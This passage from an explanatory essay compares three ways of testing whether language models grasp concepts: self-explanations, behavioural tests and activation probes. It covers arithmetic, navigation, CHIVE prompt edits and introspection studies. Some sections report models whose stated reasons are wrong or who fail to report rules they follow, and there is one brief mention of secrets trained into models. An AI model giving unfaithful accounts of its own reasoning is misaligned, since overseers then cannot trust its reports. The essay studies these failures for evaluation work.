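The same approach can show that a model has trouble with a slightly different concept from the one suspected. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, gave Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B sums of two three-digit numbers. Both models write the answer one digit at a time from the left, so they must choose the hundreds digit before writing the tens or units.

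| Sum | Tens digits add up to | Carry into the hundreds? | Hundreds digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 | 5 | No | Usually right |
| 236 + 125 | 5 | No | Usually right |
| 252 + 163 | 11 | Yes | Usually right |
| 256 + 142 | 9 | No | Often wrong |
| 246 + 155 | 9 | Yes | Often wrong |

The models usually succeed with 252 + 163, which needs a carry, and often fail with 256 + 142, which doesn't, so their failure on the sum above doesn't show that they can't carry. The errors arise when the tens digits add up to 9, because the carry into the hundreds depends on the units only in that case. The models seem to look only one digit ahead.

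Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a system with this limit would get the hundreds digit right 97.4% of the time if it guessed whenever the tens digits added up to 9. Gemma scored 97.1% and Mistral 94.6%. They treat all 19 possible totals, from 0 to 18, as equally common, but two random digits add up to 9 a tenth of the time, which would make the prediction 95%. The overall scores are close to either figure, so where the errors fall is better evidence.

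Wrong answers can also be informative. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical symbols in a row. Past a certain length, Gemini 3.7 Flash began to make mistakes, and 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low. When it had to answer in English words, 31 of 62 errors were also exactly 100 too low, as were 42 of 58 when it had to space the digits apart. The model must have dropped the hundred before writing out the number, possibly in its written reasoning.

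A system's answers sometimes follow a pattern that has nothing to do with the subject. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number when asked which of two numbers in different notations was larger, so they would have scored nearly full marks on a test that always put the larger number second.

### An irrelevant passage in an economics exam

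The experiment in *Wrong and More Confident* used 60 graduate-level problems in microeconomics, each with one verifiable answer. Every problem had a second version with an extra passage that looked relevant but changed neither the answer nor the method. Thirty-eight models answered both versions five times, with and without a request for an explanation. When they had to explain, a separate model marked their responses against a worked solution:

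| | Original problem | With irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning correct | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Answer follows from the reasoning given | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Response contains an explanation | 93.2% | 92.4% |

A reader who judged these responses by their completeness and coherence would have noticed almost nothing wrong. The mistakes were in the reasoning, where someone with the worked solution could find them. This is a problem for people who use a model to answer questions they can't solve themselves, because they have to judge its answers mostly by fluency.

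The passage made 37 of the 38 models less accurate. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six percentage points, but the passage reduced accuracy about equally with and without one. Accuracy fell by 11.4 points in models that reason by default and by 13.9 points in those with no reasoning mode, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The evidence for the "more confident" in the title is weaker. The models rated the problems 0.18 points easier on a ten-point scale when the extra passage was included, a difference that could be due to chance. The passage lowered accuracy most on the problems that models had rated easiest, but this is partly because they already failed many of the hardest ones without it and so couldn't do worse.

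A model that solves the original problem but fails the longer one probably has the concept but doesn't use it reliably. Models without a reasoning mode also became slightly more likely to repeat the same answer across the five tries, so asking the longer question again may not expose this unreliability.

### Whether the answers fit one picture

A model can also do well on every question in a test without a coherent picture of the subject. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions between places in Manhattan. One network, trained on shortest routes, found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time. Nearly all the turns it suggested were legal, so it appeared to have learned the street map.

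Legal moves are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, will choose a legal move in over 99% of positions.

They therefore compared pairs of routes. Two routes that reach the same corner on the way to the same destination should allow the same onward turns, but the network scored 0.10 on this test, where the true map would score 1. When the routes had reached different corners or were heading for different destinations, the network identified only 20% of the sequences of turns that are valid after one route but not the other.

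These failures had practical consequences. When the researchers replaced 1% of the network's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. At 10%, it fell to 8%. Another network, trained on random walks around the city, scored 0.50 on the first test and 1.00 on the second, and its routes stayed valid at the same rate of random turns.

Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough information for a single answer. But when two sets of statements left the same seating arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about what could be said next, and it scored 0.21 on this test. Such a score shows that a model's understanding of the puzzle is flawed, but it doesn't identify the flaw.

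A later method gives more detail by testing how a model extends a few examples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further on examples of the force on each planet and looked for a formula that fitted its predictions in new cases. Under Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them. The researchers found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force varied with cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and did not depend on distance.

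Researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board in the game Othello from a list of moves. It often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its board were often the same as on the real one, so it had learned enough of the board to choose a legal move.

They also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions with the force values for a few of them, and asked the models to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. But the instructions didn't say that the values were forces, so the models may not have recognised which law applied. A tester could check this by telling the models that the values are forces.

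The failure with orbits also depended on how the researchers had set up the network. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) points out that the network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues trained networks on ordinary coordinates with added noise. A network that could see 100 past positions represented the shape of the ellipse, which is how the astronomer Johannes Kepler described orbits, while one that could see only the last two represented Newton's forces.

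### What the tester has to get right

A behavioural test can find only the errors that its questions trigger. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained networks to play chess and counted the games in which the networks made an illegal move. One network did so in 17% of games when the opponent played the moves that the network rated most likely, 67% when the opponent moved at random, and 97% when the opponent chose moves to maximise the chance of an illegal reply.

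People often don't think of the right questions unprompted. In a trial by Ribeiro and colleagues, practitioners who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't. Vafa and colleagues' methods also require the tester to specify the correct structure of the domain, which is easy for a street map and much harder for a subject like economics.

Another problem is that a model may have seen published questions in training. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which changing only the numbers in maths problems could lower accuracy significantly, which suggests that models had memorised ways of solving particular problems. Templates help because they can produce new questions. The economics problems are not public, and comparing two versions of the same problem also reduces the effect of anything a model remembers about it.

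Scores also depend on details that have little to do with the concept being tested. In Dai and Fan's experiment, one leading model could count up to 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). However, the ranking of the 16 models stayed mostly the same across the 11 formats. A test in one format may therefore be reasonable for comparing models that differ widely, but a poor measure of how high any one of them can count.

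### When several wrong rules fit

As with the subtraction bugs, several rules can fit the same wrong answers. *A Case Study in Knowledge Discovery and Elicitation* (Nicholson, Boneh and colleagues, 2013) describes a test in which pupils choose the larger number in each of 24 pairs of decimals. Many younger pupils think that 0.35 is larger than 0.4 because 35 parts are more than 4. The same reasoning gives them the right answer for 5.736 and 5.62.

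The table shows what three wrong rules predict. The first three pairs are from the test, and the fourth is an invented addition.

| Pair | Correct answer | More digits means larger | Compare the digits after the point as whole numbers | The same, but a 0 just after the point makes a number small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 5.736 and 5.62 | 5.736 | 5.736 | 5.736 | 5.736 |
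| 4.7 and 4.08 | 4.7 | 4.08 | 4.08 | 4.7 |
| 4.7 and 4.05 | 4.7 | 4.05 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Adding more pairs like the first two would never distinguish these rules. The third pair distinguishes the last rule from the other two, and the fourth distinguishes the first rule from the second.

A language model that chooses 9.11 over 9.9 could be following any of the three. If the question was "Which is larger, 9.9 or 9.11?", the model could also be choosing whichever number comes second, so the tester should first swap the order of the numbers.

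The tester can then use the model's explanation to choose the next question. If the explanation is that 9.11 has more digits, the tester can ask about 4.7 and 4.05, which the model should get wrong if it follows that rule. If the explanation is that 11 is more than 9, the model should get 4.7 and 4.05 right but choose 4.08 over 4.7. If the explanation is that 9.11 is the later version, the tester can ask about 9.9 and 9.11 metres, since lengths don't have version numbers.

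This method works only for rules that a model is likely to mention. When asked how it adds, a model will probably describe carrying from the right, as Claude did, and not mention tens digits that add up to 9. A tester is more likely to find that trigger by sorting the wrong answers.

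## Explanations, probes and behavioural tests compared on the same cases

Sorting a model's wrong answers by hand is slow. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that automates much of this work. CHIVE finds odd behaviour in a model's answers and edits the prompts to find the cause. The researchers then tested whether the model's activations or its own explanations could predict the effects of those edits, which let them compare the methods on the same mistakes.

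### How CHIVE investigates a mistake

CHIVE has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. **Screen.** An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt. It writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour.
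3. **Investigate.** The investigating model makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to test possible causes. After each edit, the target model answers another 30 times, and a third model uses the yes-or-no question to count how often the behaviour occurs.
4. **Verify.** A language model acting as a judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause.

One investigation costs about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model.

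In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma said it returns 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when the investigating model renamed the parameters a and b.

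| Version of the prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original (max and min) | 87% |
| Renamed a and b | 3% |
| Renamed a and min | 17% |
| Renamed max and offset | 7% |
| Renamed upper and lower | 57% |
| Original names, without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Original names, with a comment saying what each parameter does | 73% |
| Original names, with a request to find bugs | 43% |

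Gemma usually traced the function's steps correctly before giving the wrong range. A reader who checked its explanation could therefore find the mistake and see that Gemma could do the arithmetic. The explanation didn't show that the parameter names caused the mistake, but the edits did. Gemma could state something that it couldn't reliably use, and a tester who happened to call the parameters a and b would have missed this gap.

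A model's stated reason can also be wrong. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and in its chain of thought it called the show a big hit. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 answers.

### Whether activations helped to predict the edits

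Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims, such as that renaming max and min would change how often Gemma made its mistake by at least 30 percentage points. About half of the claims were true. A predicting model read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also use one of the three tools described earlier for putting activations into words. The table gives the AUC for 1,294 claims about Gemma, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

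| Predicting model | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved the predictions overall, and two made Gemini's clearly worse, but they helped in some individual cases. In one, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. Descriptions of Gemma's activations contained no sign of the difference between models that generate text and models that don't. From this, the predictor correctly inferred that reminding Gemma what a chatbot does would not change the recommendation.

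In another case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals, but the user hadn't named a streamer. It filled in "xqc", a default value copied from an unrelated tool. The descriptions of its activations mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the resulting behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools do better with secrets that researchers trained into a model because those secrets appear nowhere in the prompt, while the cause of an ordinary mistake is often an ordinary part of the prompt.

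They also question whether the tools are needed to suggest causes. In four published cases, a natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly. Given only a description of the behaviour, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 each named the same cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 tries.

### Training a model to predict and explain its own mistakes

Karvonen and colleagues also trained two Qwen models to say whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. On new cases, both came within 0.03 of the AUC that Claude Opus 4.8 achieved by reading the conversation.

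The training carried over to prompts in which a user gave an opinion before asking a question. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing the opinion would change its answer. Afterwards, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the answer did change and 9% of those where it did not. The larger model, with 397 billion parameters, never predicted a change wrongly, but it identified only 11% of the cases where the answer changed.

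The researchers found no sign of privileged access. When Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained on the same data about one of them, that model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other did. Li and colleagues had found that the same two models had an advantage in predicting how hints affected their own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this advantage may be fragile, or that models need more training data before it appears on such varied tasks.

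Training the models to write free-form explanations had mixed results. Five other models, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, tried to predict the effects of edits with and without the explanations. Explanations from the untrained models did not help. Those from the trained models helped the weakest predictors but misled the strongest with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

Mayne and colleagues had better results with explanations, but most of their questions were choices based on a short list of details. CHIVE instead picks out strange behaviour in open-ended conversations. Explanations may therefore be less useful for predicting the mistakes testers most want to understand.

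CHIVE covers only behaviour that a clear edit to the prompt can change. A tester can just try such an edit, so Karvonen and colleagues see their comparison as a stand-in for harder cases where no edit would settle the question. The predictors couldn't change the target model's activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment, so the results don't show whether changing activations would help. CHIVE's own explanations may also be partly wrong, which is why the researchers scored predictions only against the measured effects of the edits.

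### A rule that a model follows but doesn't name

Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version imitated recipes in which a program had replaced these ingredients, and another earned a reward for leaving them out. The training never stated the rule. Agarwal then asked about 100 new dishes:

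| | Untrained | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes for which the model's own ingredients include none of the five | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Banned ingredients it says it would avoid, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Dishes for which it says a chef would use at least one of the five | 93% | 36% | 14% |

Someone who asked the trained models what they avoid would have concluded that the models had learned no such rule. The last row suggests, as Agarwal also says, that the score fell from 0.48 simply because training suppressed the words themselves, even when the model described someone else's cooking. A model that has learned not to write "garlic" will have trouble listing it. The fall doesn't mean that the models lost knowledge of themselves, since the untrained model had no ban to report.

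Agarwal also trained a probe to predict which of the five ingredients a recipe would leave out. It was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a predictor based only on how often the model left out each ingredient. Even this 6.4-point gain may have little to do with the rule, because a Scandinavian salmon dish would contain no soy sauce anyway. The model's answers about which ingredients it would personally use predicted its recipes better than the probe did, with 87.8% accuracy. Agarwal concludes that the model could access the information but couldn't list its constraints on request.

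That conclusion calls for caution for two reasons. First, the self-report question was almost the same as the question that measured compliance in the table, so the model may only have done the same task twice. Second, the model left garlic out of only 19% of recipes in the probing experiment, which doesn't fit a model that avoids all five ingredients for about 90% of dishes. The probing figures may come from a different version of the model or a different prompt. The probe and the self-report can still be compared, because both predicted the same recipes.

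The study covers one small model and a rule about words rather than a concept. But it shows that a system can reliably do something it fails to mention when asked, so a poor explanation doesn't necessarily indicate a gap in understanding.

### A change that a probe detects but the model doesn't report

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered some of a model's activations while it processed a question, then asked the model whether its computation had changed. Ferrara also asked this in matched runs with no alteration, to measure how often the model said yes anyway. The study tested eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters.

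None of the models could tell altered runs from unaltered ones. For the two models with the most data, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the reports had an AUC of 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of runs, about the same as guessing. But a linear probe detected the alteration with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, where guessing would give 50%. In later layers, the probes made no errors on 48 test cases. Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen to report such alterations, and it answered correctly in all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs, so the test could detect a model that was able to report them.

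Ferrara defines a ratio for comparing what a model reports with what a probe recovers:

ρ = (rate of "yes" with an alteration − rate of "yes" without one) / (probe accuracy − 0.5)

A ratio near 1 would mean that the reports contained nearly as much information as the probe found. Across the two models, the difference in the rate of "yes" was 0.0014. Dividing this by 0.458 for Qwen and 0.250 for Mistral gives ratios of about 0.003 and 0.006. These ratios are not evidence of even a weak ability, because the difference becomes negative if unreadable replies count as reporting no change.

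Qwen always answered that nothing had changed, but its stated confidence averaged 62% in altered runs and 86% in unaltered ones. The confidence ratings distinguished the two kinds of run with an AUC of 0.647. A tester who recorded only the yes-or-no answers would have missed this difference.

These alterations differ from ordinary gaps in understanding because a model's usual training doesn't teach it to describe sudden changes to its activations, whereas it does include many explanations of fractions. The study shows that a self-report can omit information that a probe reads easily, but it provides little evidence about how well models explain concepts.

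### Wrong answers that a probe misses

Probes can also miss failures that are easy to identify by having the model try again. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, collected wrong solutions to hard maths problems from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They restarted the model from several points in each solution and sorted the failures by how often it then succeeded:

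- **Capability gap:** it succeeded at most a tenth of the time from every point, including the start.
- **Fatal step:** it could recover until a particular step, after which it almost always failed.
- **Near miss:** it could still recover from every point tested.

A near miss resembles a slip, while a capability gap is more likely to involve a gap in understanding, although a very long calculation could also cause a capability gap. The researchers then tested a probe trained to predict whether a solution's final answer was right. For Qwen3-8B, the probe classified 47% of near misses as probably right, compared with 81% of solutions with a fatal step. The figure for capability gaps was within two percentage points of 81%, so the probe missed about four-fifths of the failures most likely to come from a gap in understanding.

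A probe trained differently but applied to the same layers reversed the order of near misses and fatal steps. The pattern therefore depends on the probe as well as the activations. The probe also added little information beyond what was in the text. Its AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.77 for a program that used only features such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked.

A probe that detects errors better on its own may still add less when combined with the model's output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, probes using only activations detected errors better when models recalled security identifiers than when they answered multiple-choice questions. But adding activations to the output improved detection less for recall, because the output already revealed most of those errors.

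### Strengths and weaknesses of the three methods

| | Explanation | Behavioural tests | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Conversation with the model | Conversation with the model, usually many times | The model's activations |
| Main cost | An expert to check the explanation | Designing questions and running them repeatedly | Labelled examples and controls; cheap to reuse |
| Can it reveal an unsuspected gap? | Yes, if the model states the wrong idea | Yes, if some question triggers the error and someone notices the pattern | Rarely, because the tester must choose what to look for |
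| Typical false alarm | The model misread the question or can't put its knowledge into words | The question is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong | The probe detects hard questions instead of missing knowledge |
| Typical miss | The model recites a definition it can't use | No question triggers the error | The model is wrong in a way that looks like knowledge |

When two methods disagree, the disagreement can suggest what to check next:

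| Disagreement | What it may mean | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is correct, but the model fails the tests | It can state the concept but not use it, or it misread the questions | Reword the questions and describe any pictures |
| The explanation is wrong, but the model passes the tests | It understands more than it can say, or the tests are too easy | Ask questions on which the stated rule gives a wrong answer |
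| The probe finds the right answer, but the model gives a wrong one | It has information that it doesn't use, or the probe worked out the answer | Check the output probabilities, then change the activations |
| The probe finds nothing, but the model passes the tests | The probe failed | Try other layers and kinds of probe |
| The explanation omits something that edits show to matter | The explanation is incomplete or unfaithful | Rely on the edits to predict new answers |

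*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out two possibilities that the last disagreement leaves open. The computation behind the explanation may ignore the real cause of the answer, or it may use that cause even though the explanation doesn't name it. Both produce the same text, so only evidence from inside the model can distinguish them. A tester who only wants to predict the next mistake doesn't need that evidence.

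Agreement can also mislead. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) compared models' descriptions of their habits with ratings of their behaviour. On average, the self-reports correlated with people's ratings at only 0.09. For responsiveness, the correlation was 0.18 with people's ratings but 0.53 with language models' ratings. A language model that marks another model's explanation may likewise share its mistakes, so the tester should also check the explanation against a worked answer or ask an expert.

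### One case with all three methods

Here is an invented case that uses the methods in sequence. An open model explains that when a price rises by 20% and then falls by 20%, the changes cancel out. In fact, £100 rises to £120, and 20% of £120 is £24, so the final price is £96. The explanation suggests a gap, but at least two wrong rules would fit it:

| Changes to £100 | Correct | Percentages always add up | Equal rises and falls cancel |
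|---|---|---|---|
| Up 20% | £120 | £120 | £120 |
| Up 20%, down 20% | £96 | £100 | £100 |
| Up 10%, up 10% | £121 | £120 | £121 |
| Up 50%, down 40% | £90 | £110 | £90 |

The tester writes 40 new questions like the last two, some about salaries and populations, and asks each in a new conversation. In 33 of them, the model gives the answer that adding the percentages would produce, but it correctly answers questions with a single percentage change. These results make a slip unlikely and favour the broader rule.

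The tester then edits the questions so that the price falls by 20% "of its new value". Only 5 of the 40 answers are now wrong, so the model can do the calculation. But the edit also specifies what the second percentage refers to, which is the idea the model seemed to lack. The improvement can't show whether the model already had that idea.

A probe may help here. Suppose the tester asks the model whether a price that rises by 25% and then falls by 22% ends up higher than it started. The correct answer is no, because £100 becomes £97.50, but adding the percentages gives a rise of 3%, and the model says yes. The tester first checks whether the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" distinguish cases where the price ends up higher from cases where it doesn't. If they don't, the tester trains a probe to predict the correct answer, using many examples where adding the percentages gives the wrong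 one. Without these examples, the probe could succeed by reading only the sum.

If the probe works on new numbers in a late layer but not in an early one, where both percentages are already readable, the model has probably worked out the right answer without using it. The tester can change the activations that the probe reads and see whether the model's answer changes. The tester can also try a prompt that reminds the model to apply each percentage in turn.

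If the probe finds nothing, the tester needs evidence that it could have found something. Villuri and colleagues tested Qwen3-0.6B on a puzzle about an ant moving around a grid, and the model agreed with every statement about where the ant finished. A probe could barely tell true statements from false ones for paths of four to six moves (AUC 0.58), but it did better for paths of two or three moves (0.70). Since the method could find information on the easier task, it is more plausible that the model hadn't worked out the longer paths. In the percentage case, the tester could try the same kind of probe on single changes, which the model gets right. If the probe works there but not for two changes, the model probably lacks the idea and needs to learn it.

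A tester without access to the activations would have to stop after the edits, but would still know which mistakes to expect and which wording prevents most of them. The sequence also works only if the model's explanation includes its wrong rule. For a mistake like Gemma's, the tester would have to start from the wrong answers, as CHIVE does.
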